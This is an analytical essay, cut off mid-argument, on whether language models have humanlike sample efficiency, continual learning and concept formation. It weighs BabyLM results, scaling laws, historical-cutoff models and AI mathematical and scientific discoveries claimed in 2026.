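Suppose a bus runs every 20 minutes from 6:00 to midnight. Ana hears the first three departure times and works out the rest. Ben memorizes all 55. Both can then answer any question about the timetable, so an examiner can't tell from their answers who knows the rule. The number of examples each of them needed is more revealing, because Ana can't have memorized the 52 times she never heard. If the company moves the whole timetable five minutes later, Ana needs to hear one new time and Ben needs to hear 55.

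In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen separates two conclusions that people draw from poor sample efficiency, meaning that a learner gains little from each example. The first is that an AI system would need vastly more data or computing power than a person to do AI research. The second, which is his main point, is that we have little reason to think a system that needed so much data contains the algorithms that make people both quick learners and good at finding new ideas. He was replying to Nick Tarleton, who had suggested that an inefficient learner might still match people with a feasible amount of brute force. That is a good answer only to the first conclusion.

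But Ana may have already known that buses tend to run at regular intervals. If so, her three examples were enough only because of what she had learned before.

### Building a model and teaching it one more skill

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. It estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as much, and close to a million times as much at the upper end.

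These figures describe the data used to build a model. Once built, a model can learn some new things, such as the rules of a small game, from very little data, as long as they stay in its input. Training another skill into its weights takes much more. According to the essay, companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for polishing Word documents. An educated person can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

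This comparison is fairer than the one with 200 million words, because both learners have already had a general education. It is still imperfect, because a company that sells a model to millions of people wants it to handle every odd request, and some of those experts are there to cover such requests. The essay's driving example has a similar problem. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if her 16 years of physical experience count as training, she has used 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo's or Tesla's systems. But those companies need a driver far more reliable than a teenager, and their networks have to fit in a car's computer.

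### The 300-times test

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked Benson-Tilsen to name things that AI would not do soon but a general intelligence could. One of Benson-Tilsen's answers was matching the language models of the day with 300 times less training data. He later wrote that he would be very surprised if a system trained on 1,000 times less human data soon reached modern performance on language tasks. He accepted that such a system would know fewer facts, since it can only know what fits in its training set.

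He has also mentioned a stricter test, which is to achieve performance like GPT-4's with less than ten times the text a well-read adult has read. An adult who read about a book a week for 40 years would have read 2,000 books, or 200 million words at 100,000 words per book, so the limit would be 2 billion words. The table compares that limit with a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the essay's range, and assumes four tokens for every three words.

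| Training data | Tokens | Words | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, low estimate | 10 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 75 million |
| 300 times less | 33 billion | 25 billion | 250,000 |
| 1,000 times less | 10 billion | 7.5 billion | 75,000 |
| Ten well-read adults | 2.7 billion | 2 billion | 20,000 |

A model could pass the 300-times test after training on 125 times as much text as the well-read adult has read. To meet the yardstick of ten adults, it would have to train on about 3,750 times less text than the frontier model, or 37,500 times less if the frontier model used 100 trillion tokens.

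Benson-Tilsen doesn't base his argument on any of these numbers. A system that met the strictest standard would confuse him and scare him somewhat more, but he doesn't think it would necessarily mean that general intelligence was imminent. He also doesn't think that needing huge amounts of data strongly implies that general intelligence is far off. If it were close, he would expect efficiency to jump suddenly in particular areas. For example, a system might invent much more interesting mathematics from little or no mathematical text.

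### Borrowed training

A developer could easily appear to pass by using distillation, which here means recording an existing language model's activations and training a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model might do well after seeing very little text, but Benson-Tilsen says this would miss the point, because the developer could just as well copy the large model's weights and claim to have used no data at all.

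The large model's activations and the text it writes are useful only because it has already learned from trillions of tokens. So a fair count has to include the data used to train every model that helped with the teaching. It doesn't have to include problems that a system sets itself or attempts that it checks by running a program, and Benson-Tilsen explicitly allows extra computation and thinking. Ana may think about her three departure times for as long as she likes, provided she doesn't ask Ben.

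### The BabyLM Challenge

Most of the evidence about learning language from little text comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Since 2025, they have been limited to about ten passes through their text. The rules otherwise don't limit computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies suggesting that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

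A standard test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score close to 90%.

The winning methods mostly changed the network or what it was trained to predict. In the 2023 winner, each layer took input from all the earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. In 2025, one winner used diffusion, in which a model learns to restore text with varying amounts missing, and another more often hid the words its model was worst at predicting. Many entrants trained on simple text before complex text, as in a child's experience, but an order chosen by hand didn't reliably help.

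GPT-BERT has the best BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues found, 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Progress has been slow since then. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in the 100-million-word division beat retrained versions of GPT-BERT. The winner averaged 58.4 on a set of language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best GPT-BERT. In the smaller division, the winner was one point ahead of the best GPT-BERT. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the new edition's leaderboard was 80.75% on 6 May 2026.

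GPT-BERT's record is also flawed by Benson-Tilsen's standard, because a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like passages that a much larger language model had written.

BLiMP scores overstate the small models' abilities. Charpentier and colleagues found that some matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP but scored below both that model and people on broader tests of language understanding. On a test of everyday knowledge about the world, they did little better than guessing.

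The small models also do badly on some grammar that children master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the "is" of the main clause to the front. A learner who has met mostly short sentences might instead learn to move the *first* "is", which gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on transcripts of conversations with children don't reliably follow the main-clause rule. In another study that Bazin and colleagues review, models barely beat chance at forming questions, and they did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. They seem to have learned a rule of thumb that works on common sentences, and training on more sentences of the same kind didn't teach them the general rule.

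### Is the need for data fundamental?

Demski changed his mind about data when he read about BabyLM. In the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he agreed that language models need far more data than people, and that this would suggest a long wait for general intelligence if it continued. But he argued that BabyLM had matched the competence of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about as much text as a person encounters. He added that companies that run short of data could use similar methods, and that their models might then generalise better too. Benson-Tilsen asked whether this meant the BabyLM models do much worse than current ones, and what the point was.

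OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 7 billion words, so a model that matches it after training on 100 million words has used about 70 times less text. That is an improvement in learning and not just a weaker model. But it only matches the abilities of a 2019 model, while the 300-times test requires matching those of a 2025 model. Almost any few million words of English contain much of the grammar that BLiMP tests, but not the methods of organic chemistry.

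Charpentier and colleagues also looked into testing the models by prompting alone, without further training for each task, but concluded that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. They cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The bottom of that range is roughly ten well-read adults' worth of text. So with current methods, a model needs a lot of data before it can learn quickly from a few examples, and this limit matters more for general intelligence than grammar does.

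Demski's other reason was that larger models get more out of the same data. He compared current models to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might need only a bigger brain. Researchers at DeepMind measured the effect of size in their 2022 "Chinchilla" study. They found that a model's prediction error is roughly

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. E is the error that no amount of size or data removes. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation in the best way between size and data, the middle term is β/α times the last one. An infinitely large network would make the middle term vanish. The developer could then let the last term grow until the total error was the same as before, and so reduce the data by a factor of

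(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. The essay on data rounds it to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

The formula summarises experiments on ordinary transformers, and nobody has tested it anywhere near infinite size. A different training method could have different constants, which is roughly what Demski hopes for. But the calculation is evidence against the idea that the same methods will become as data-efficient as people once the networks are large enough.

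### Evolution and the senses

Evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so one could argue that training on trillions of tokens only gives a model what a child inherits.

The essay replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that much training. Its 3 billion or so letters, at two bits each, hold at most 750 megabytes, and LLaMa-3.1-405B's weights take up about a thousand times as much. Evolution could still have built in a few very useful assumptions, such as that the world contains solid objects, and these can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The essay suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the brain does most of the learning within a lifetime.

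If that is right, the objection doesn't help the ideas-present hypothesis much. The comparison between people and models would be unfair if people had a head start in knowledge, but a head start in how to learn would be evidence that people have an algorithmic idea that language models lack.

The other objection is that children also see, hear and touch the world. Counting this sensory input, the essay estimates a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which still leaves a gap of about a thousand times. This figure depends heavily on how one converts sensory input into tokens. The essay's better argument is that people born blind miss most of this data and are just as intelligent. Its claim that deaf people take in far less language is weaker, since a deaf child in a signing family gets plenty of it.

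BabyLM offered entrants captioned images for several years. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that none of the 2025 models trained on images beat the organisers' baselines. This suggests that anyone who explains children's efficiency by their senses must also explain how children use them so well. The result doesn't show that sight is useless for learning language, because only one team took part in 2025 and the organisers supplied the images already processed, which may have held the models back.

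Changing the kind of text has made little consistent difference either. Bazin and colleagues describe one model that got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as when trained on Wikipedia, though in another study a developmentally realistic mixture did better. They conclude that models and infants probably learn in different ways. But linguists disagree about how much children need speech addressed to them, so a model's failure to benefit from it is only modest evidence for that conclusion.

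Companies also have little reason to fix any of this while data is affordable. According to the essay, a single expensive training run can pay for itself over billions of uses. A model can therefore be profitable even if it has to read every public program on the internet before it can write one, a requirement that would make a person unemployable. The best-funded developers' heavy use of data is thus weaker evidence about what is possible than it would be if they had tried hard to use less. The BabyLM entrants do try hard to use less, but they have academic budgets.

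### Continual learning

Continual learning means continuing to learn during use and retaining what is learned. A new employee may take three months to learn how her company works, and then remembers it. A language model can pick up the same information from documents in its input, but loses it once the documents are removed.

Developers could train a model further on each day's work. But the same weights hold old and new knowledge, so training on new material alone tends to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old material reduces the damage but takes more computation. Training also usually needs many examples, and a day's work may contain only one of each kind, so poor retention and poor sample efficiency are partly the same problem.

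The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest trained its model further during the test, which shows that changing the weights during use can work on a narrow set of puzzles. The contest didn't test whether the model kept its other abilities or whether it could continue learning for months.

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and store what the model learns as text. A model that reads its full history, or a good summary of it, at the start of each session can act on what happened last month. Theory doesn't rule out text fully replacing weight updates, since a transformer that can write unlimited text can express any computation. GPT-6 Astra's results with ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, where it carried forward only its own notes, also support this approach. But most people's attempts at these games lasted under ten minutes, and notes that are enough for a short game may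 not be enough for learning a new profession.

A model can also have a written method and still carry it out poorly. When Apple's researchers gave models the full Tower of Hanoi algorithm, their performance barely improved. Someone who has to look up every Finnish ending can't follow a conversation, however good her notes are. With practice she stops needing the notes and can concentrate on what people are saying. A model with fixed weights has to start from its notes every time. Stronger models follow written methods better, so this may matter less as models improve, but the ten-minute games can't show how much less.

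Benson-Tilsen thinks people practise short tasks in a pattern that builds up to long ones. He expects that extra computing power will, at any given time, slightly extend what AI systems can do, but that their gains won't build on one another as people's do. One could test this by giving a system 50 related tasks in an unfamiliar subject over several weeks and counting the examples it needs for each. If notes are a good substitute for continual learning, the system should need far fewer examples for the fiftieth task than for the first, and should still be able to do the first.

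## Forming new concepts and making discoveries

People who study a subject for years sometimes add something to it that nobody taught them. Benson-Tilsen thinks we should look for a modest form of this ability, which every child has, in AI systems. In 2026, companies and researchers credited AI systems with discoveries in mathematics and biology. How much we can learn about general intelligence from each discovery depends on what kind of thing it added to its field.

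### Results, combinations and concepts

A spinning skater turns faster when she pulls in her arms, and a planet speeds up as its orbit brings it closer to the sun. One concept, angular momentum, explains both. A body's angular momentum is its mass times its distance from the centre times its sideways speed, and it stays the same as long as nothing pushes the body sideways. Halving the distance therefore doubles the sideways speed.

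A new result is a truth that nobody had established before, such as the answer to an old mathematical question. A new combination puts known ideas together. In the 1930s, Chester Carlson invented photocopying by combining static electricity with materials that conduct when light falls on them. A new concept organises a whole domain and lets people ask questions they couldn't ask before. The concept of angular momentum let physicists ask where the Earth's spin goes as the tides slow it down. It goes into the moon's orbit, which is why the moon moves almost four centimetres further away each year.

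The categories overlap, since angular momentum is a product of three older quantities. One commenter told Benson-Tilsen that creativity mostly consists of combining concepts, and that very clever people have better building blocks and search through them more efficiently. But a short program could print thousands of products of mass, distance and speed, and the hard part is noticing which of them deserves a name. Benson-Tilsen made a similar point about mathematical definitions. A script could produce endless definitions by filling in a template, and he guessed that some would be new and useful, but this wouldn't impress him much. He would be impressed if a language model had been the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature.

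### Originary learning

In the dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from arriving at it yourself, which he calls having it in an "originary" way. It doesn't matter whether somebody else had the idea first. For example, a girl who works out for herself that 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 must be equal has learned this in an originary way.

Benson-Tilsen thinks children learn most things like this. A child works out largely by herself that certain objects go together because people sit on them, and then learns that they are called "chairs". He says that language models and image generators don't do that, and that when we ask whether general intelligence is close, we are really asking about this ability.

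A machine could meet this standard without making a historic discovery. Benson-Tilsen guesses that nearly all children have nearly everything that human intelligence requires, and that people underrate how much a child does to build her picture of the world. But the standard is hard to apply, because a copied idea can look exactly like one the learner came up with herself. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what the learner was exposed to.

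The claim that neural networks never learn this way is too strong if taken literally. Nanda's small network developed its circular method of addition without copying it, though the method works for only one kind of sum. Benson-Tilsen similarly says that AlphaZero's network probably contains some structure of its own, but not most of the concepts that mathematicians find interesting. He also came to think that AI systems might soon show a partial, impoverished form of concept formation, because some concept formation may respond to quick feedback. He would think general intelligence was much closer if a model produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them.

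### Connecting the dots

The two men disagreed most directly about one experiment. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues took language models that had finished their main training and trained them further on scattered clues. In one task, the clues were distances from other cities to a city identified only by a code name, such as about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

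In another task, the clues were inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could often write down the function. In a third, it saw single coin flips and could report whether the coin was biased. The models did this without chain of thought, and sometimes succeeded where a model given the examples in its prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially when the hidden structure was complicated.

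Demski counts this as slight creativity because the model ended up with explicit knowledge that was nowhere in its training data. He expects the ability to grow as models get larger and developers work on it. He suggests that a future system might reach the "inductive closure" of human knowledge, his term for everything that follows from what people know by repeated deduction and generalisation.

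Benson-Tilsen replied that the experiment shows a model attaching a label to mental elements it already had, and that this is not the important part. Demski thought this was a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which a skeptic finds the essence of creativity in whatever machines can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen answered that Demski might have misunderstood the paper because he had only skimmed it.

Benson-Tilsen is right about the Paris task. Paris appeared in an enormous number of sentences in the model's training data, and the model only had to identify which familiar city the code name stood for. The function task supports Demski slightly better, since the model had to assemble an answer such as "multiply by three and add two". But the parts were familiar, so the answer was at most a new combination of them.

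However, Demski claimed only a little creativity for the models, and the experiment does show part of what concept formation requires. Someone who invents a concept must first notice that scattered observations have something in common, and the models did that, but they never had to form a new concept. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) has the same limitation. It taught GPT-4o descriptions of fictional chatbots and then showed it samples of their replies. GPT-4o could sometimes name the chatbot, but only from among those it had already read about.

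### Deleting an idea from the training data

A cleaner experiment would remove a concept from the training data and test whether the model can recover it. Benson-Tilsen once suggested deleting every mention of angular momentum but keeping ordinary momentum and rotation. Developers would then give the trained model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions that need the missing concept. He said correct answers would surprise and impress him.

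Another commenter expected a reasoning model to pass. He thought that a model given several problems where angular momentum helps would notice that the same quantity kept appearing, and he asked whether Benson-Tilsen really expected otherwise.

Benson-Tilsen looked into the history and decided his example was badly underspecified. Modern textbooks define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying two arrows in space. If the developers leave the cross product in, they give away much of the answer, but physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone wrote down the cross product. It's also unclear whether to delete all the later ideas whose definitions use angular momentum. He concluded that most concepts are "smeared out" over intellectual history, so there is no clear boundary between what to delete and what to keep.

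This makes a single pass or fail hard to interpret, but a graded version of the experiment could still be useful. Developers could train several models, deleting progressively more from the training data, starting with the name and formula, then the cross product, then Kepler's law about how planets speed up, and so on. A model that forms concepts should need more examples as more is deleted but still learn the concept, while one that relies on related material left in the data should fail abruptly once that material is gone. The cost of training a capable model several times probably explains why this remains a thought experiment.

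A still stricter proposal was to train a system only on the formal rules of set theory, with no human text, and see whether it could do well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Benson-Tilsen said that would be "really crazy to see". He was much less confident about whether such a system could prove a particular famous theorem, because any single theorem might need surprisingly few new concepts.

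*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses an easier method that leaves the training data unchanged. It rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, then asks models to reconstruct the solution. But a model that has read about a discovery hundreds of times may still recognise it, so success in this test is much weaker evidence than success after the relevant training data has been deleted.

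### Models from the past

Training only on text from before a certain date avoids having to choose what to delete. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature, describes several attempts to build such models.

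The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. At one point the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics of the period but didn't connect the phenomena.

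The near miss is weak evidence of discovery, because Newton had argued that light consists of particles and nineteenth-century books discussed his view at length. The failures are also weak evidence of an inability to make discoveries. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla's model has 3.3 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens, roughly 450 times fewer than a low estimate for a frontier model. A model that small would probably do badly at unfamiliar physics regardless of when its training text was written.

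One way to deal with this is to train two models with the same design on different text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion weights, trained only on text written before 1931. On a programming test, they compared models of this kind with models of the same design trained on the modern web. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, with some example Python programs in its prompt. Any difference in results between the paired models must come from their training text.

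*Introducing talkie* includes a solution that illustrates what the older models could do. The prompt contained a program that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the program that restores it. The model's answer is nearly the same program, with a minus sign in place of the plus. The model had not been trained on any Python, so it must have learned what the sign did from the prompt. But people had written about ciphers, and how to undo them, for centuries before 1931.

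Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions as targets for such models, including Carlson's photocopying patent, Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper describing his machines. These targets test different abilities. Most parts of a photocopier or a helicopter were known in 1930, so a model could succeed by combining them. Turing had to make the vague notion of a mechanical procedure precise, which is much closer to forming a concept.

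The cutoff is hard to enforce. Zhang reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because some historical documents have wrong dates and scanned collections contain errors. Levine's team nevertheless describe such models as free of contamination by construction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to check for leaks, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can accurately describe events after its cutoff, later text has leaked into its training data. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. A few pages of a modern encyclopedia in the training data could spoil the relativity test.

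The opposite problem has received less attention. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text is supposed to end in 1840, and finds that its knowledge becomes sparse well before then. Most of its material on the Qing dynasty comes from court chronicles, which stop in 1820 because officials compiled the next reign's chronicle only in 1856. Any cutoff has this effect to some degree, since much of the writing about an event appears years later. A model with a 1911 cutoff might be trained on a great deal of text about steam engines but only a little about special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. It would have less knowledge of the physics of 1911 than a physicist did at the time.

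None of the models Zhang describes has recovered relativity, but they were all too weak for their failure to be strong evidence. Levine's team planned a GPT-3-level model for summer 2026. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports the team's estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in 2022. A fair test of current methods would also have to include the later stages of training, rewarding the model for solving problems that a physicist in 1911 could have set and checked.

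### Is there a hard limit?

Some writers think such tests are bound to fail. In Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, the writer Adam Mastroianni imagines an AI trained on everything the ancient Greeks knew, which replies that the moon is a god when asked how to land on it. This answer is plausible because training favours whatever people usually say. But the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras, who had read far less than such an AI would have, taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth.

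*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) presents the limit as a formal bound. It gives each training example a date and argues that language models inevitably fail beyond the distribution their examples came from. The strength of this claim depends on how broadly that distribution is defined. Nanda's network could add pairs of numbers it had never seen, so a model can sometimes find answers that are absent from its training data. A defender could reply that those pairs came from the same distribution, but then the bound isn't very informative until someone specifies which discoveries lie outside it. The bound is more convincing for discoveries that require new measurements, because reasoning can't replace an experiment that nobody has done. But general relativity didn't require a new experiment, since Einstein worked from facts that were already published.

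*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 40 of them are of species she has seen exactly once, the chance that her next sighting is a species new to her is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The paper applies this method, called Good–Turing estimation, to facts in training text. Discoveries are absent from the text, so they must come from the share of facts that the model hasn't seen, which is also where its fabrications come from. The paper describes a small frontier of promising conjectures with far more falsehoods beyond it, but concludes that even the frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from errors. A system can still make discoveries, but it must be able to check its guesses, which is much easier in mathematics than in most sciences.

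### Zahavy's missing jump

The most developed argument for a limit on LLMs' ability to make discoveries is in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind. It builds on a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and then deduces consequences to compare with experience.

Zahavy connects this to three kinds of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. If you know that rain wets the street and that it rained, you can deduce that the street is wet. If it rained on 50 days and the street was wet each time, you can infer by induction that rain wets the street. If you find the street wet and conclude that it probably rained, you are using abduction, which means proposing an explanation. Zahavy counts the invention of a new rule as abduction too.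 He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms.

General relativity is his test case. He first argues that induction could not have produced it, because the old theory had almost no error to learn from. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system that only reduces its prediction errors might also have added Vulcan.

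Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because deduction starts from axioms and cannot supply them. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. The model might even have avoided a mistake that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann made in 1913. They came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations conflicted with Newton's law for weak gravity, and correcting this took two more years.

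Zahavy traces the assumptions themselves to imagined physical experience. Einstein imagined that a man falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in an elevator accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy thinks that to do something similar, an AI would need a simulated world it could act in, not just text. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that he accepts that language models can do a simpler kind of abduction, choosing the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

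Zahavy's history supports the claim about induction better than the claim about language models. In his account, Einstein was working on a contradiction between two theories, because gravity acted instantly at a distance in Newton's theory, while electromagnetic effects did not in the newer theory of electromagnetism. This gave Einstein a signal that didn't come from failed predictions. Zahavy thinks an AI could notice such a contradiction. Developers could then reward a model for proposing theories that remove contradictions.

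The claim that language models can't make abductive jumps also fits poorly with results that Zahavy treats as relevant. He says ARC-AGI puzzles require such a jump, because two to five examples are too few for statistics. Six months after his paper, Claude Opus 5 solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra later played the ARC-AGI-3 games in a way that was at least a simple form of the "thinking by doing" that he says is missing. These results don't refute his narrower claim about causes that no existing language describes, because the games rely only on very basic ideas.

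Zahavy's evidence that a body is necessary is weak. Einstein imagined an elevator in deep space without ever having stood in one. He reported that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but people are unreliable at describing how their own minds work. Hla's experiment doesn't support Zahavy much either. Hla gave his model the elevator scenario, so a person had already supplied the imagined experience, and the model still couldn't use it.

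Relativity is also a very demanding test of general intelligence. Thousands of physicists in 1907 had read the same journals as Einstein and had bodies like his, but didn't make his discovery. A model that passed a clean version of Hassabis's test would be very strong evidence of concept formation, but one that failed might still be able to do what a child does. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and most of the reported AI discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics.

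### What AI systems found in 2026

In mathematics, unlike physics, every theorem already follows from the axioms. Demski uses the term "deductive closure" for everything people could infer by combining what they already know, which includes a proof of an open conjecture. Finding that proof may still take a new concept, because a proof without one could be impossibly long. So someone has to look at how a proof works to tell whether its author formed a new concept.

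Test scores are the easiest results to discount as evidence of discovery. FrontierMath is the research organisation Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in its top tier, then solved the last one that no AI had managed. A correct answer on this test is not a discovery, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, which also makes the test easy to mark.

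In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The result was new, but a person had posed the question. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called it "genuine conceptual progress". Mullainathan said that the system had not relied on simple brute force and had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. It also drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he didn't think it resembled the kind of leap Einstein made.

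Mullainathan's judgment carries some weight because he worked on Vafa's orbit study and so is hardly an AI enthusiast. The disproof looks like a modest example of the invention that Demski expected from theorem-proving models. It is evidence against the absorbed-work hypothesis, at least the version in which models can only recombine what they have absorbed. It helps less in deciding between Demski's and Benson-Tilsen's views, because Benson-Tilsen had already allowed for partial concept formation.

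OpenAI's results are more numerous and harder to assess. In September it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* mentions a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

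Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This is strong verification if the formal statement means what the authors think it means. OpenAI acknowledges that results without such proofs could contain errors. Outsiders can check the finished arguments, but they can't run the model, so they can't repeat the process that produced those arguments or measure how much the developers guided it. Lean also doesn't check whether a definition is interesting, so it would accept a proof consisting of 400 pages of cases just as it would accept one that introduces a notion as fruitful as curvature.

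The biological example is in dispute. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If so, Claude may have contributed anything from the decisive idea to a good summary of other people's work. Comparing a dated record of what the group gave Claude with what Claude added would settle much of this. Until then, the case is poor evidence of concept formation, even if the enzyme system is exactly as Anthropic describes it.

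Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated the human and AI contributions more clearly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. People supplied the questions, and the agents did all the engineering. The original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. The study shows that agents can execute research competently and still fall far short of a contribution that experts accept, even when somebody else has chosen the question. Two cases can't establish how often such agents fail, and the rejections don't show which ability was missing.

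### Did the skeptics change the definition?

Demski's complaint about "god-of-the-gaps" arguments fairly describes many skeptics. If people who changed their minds about chess and conversation now say that solving an 80-year-old problem isn't creative because it produced only a result, they seem to be doing the same thing again.

Benson-Tilsen's earlier predictions count against the charge in his case. When he proposed the 300-times test, before any of these discoveries, he also said there were two other things language models probably wouldn't do on their own in the next few years. They wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians, and they wouldn't do insightful science. He did not list solving open problems. He expected AI systems to do very impressive things on problems, or parts of problems, that he called "highly algebraic",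 where one can get far by manipulating existing ideas. He thought it would be harder for them to come up with many concepts for understanding some material, then treat those concepts as the new material and start again.

So he distinguished proofs from concepts in advance, and the Erdős disproof doesn't contradict his prediction. But the prediction is vague. "Many", "interesting" and "on its own" are all open to interpretation, and he admitted that he can't always tell beforehand how algebraic a problem is. If a system solves a problem, he can conclude that the problem was more algebraic than it looked. That may be true, but it means that almost no single proof could count against his view.

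The small abstractions in the Erdős disproof offer a more direct test. In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen wrote that the performances of current AI can have at most two of three qualities: being interesting, being better than any human's, and being general, meaning that they reflect an understanding that applies across domains. The disproof has the first two. To test for the third, mathematicians could look for an unrelated problem where one of the disproof's abstractions would help, and see whether the system recognises this without a hint. They could then change the problem so that the abstraction no longer quite fits, and see whether the system can adapt it.

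## Whether rising capability shows that the ideas are present

A skeptic can find a special explanation for any one achievement, so many people put more weight on the overall trend. In the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski began with a simple argument from this trend. He rated the writing of GPT-1 (2018) at elementary-school level, GPT-2 at middle school, GPT-3 at high school, GPT-4 (2023) at undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus (2024) at graduate level. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn mostly from data that people produce, so they might well level off in the human range. Demski agreed that this refuted the argument in that form.

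### What the trend would have to prove

A more careful version has three premises:

1. Each year, AI systems do tasks that earlier ones couldn't.
2. The newer tasks demand more novelty than the older ones did.
3. This trend will continue.

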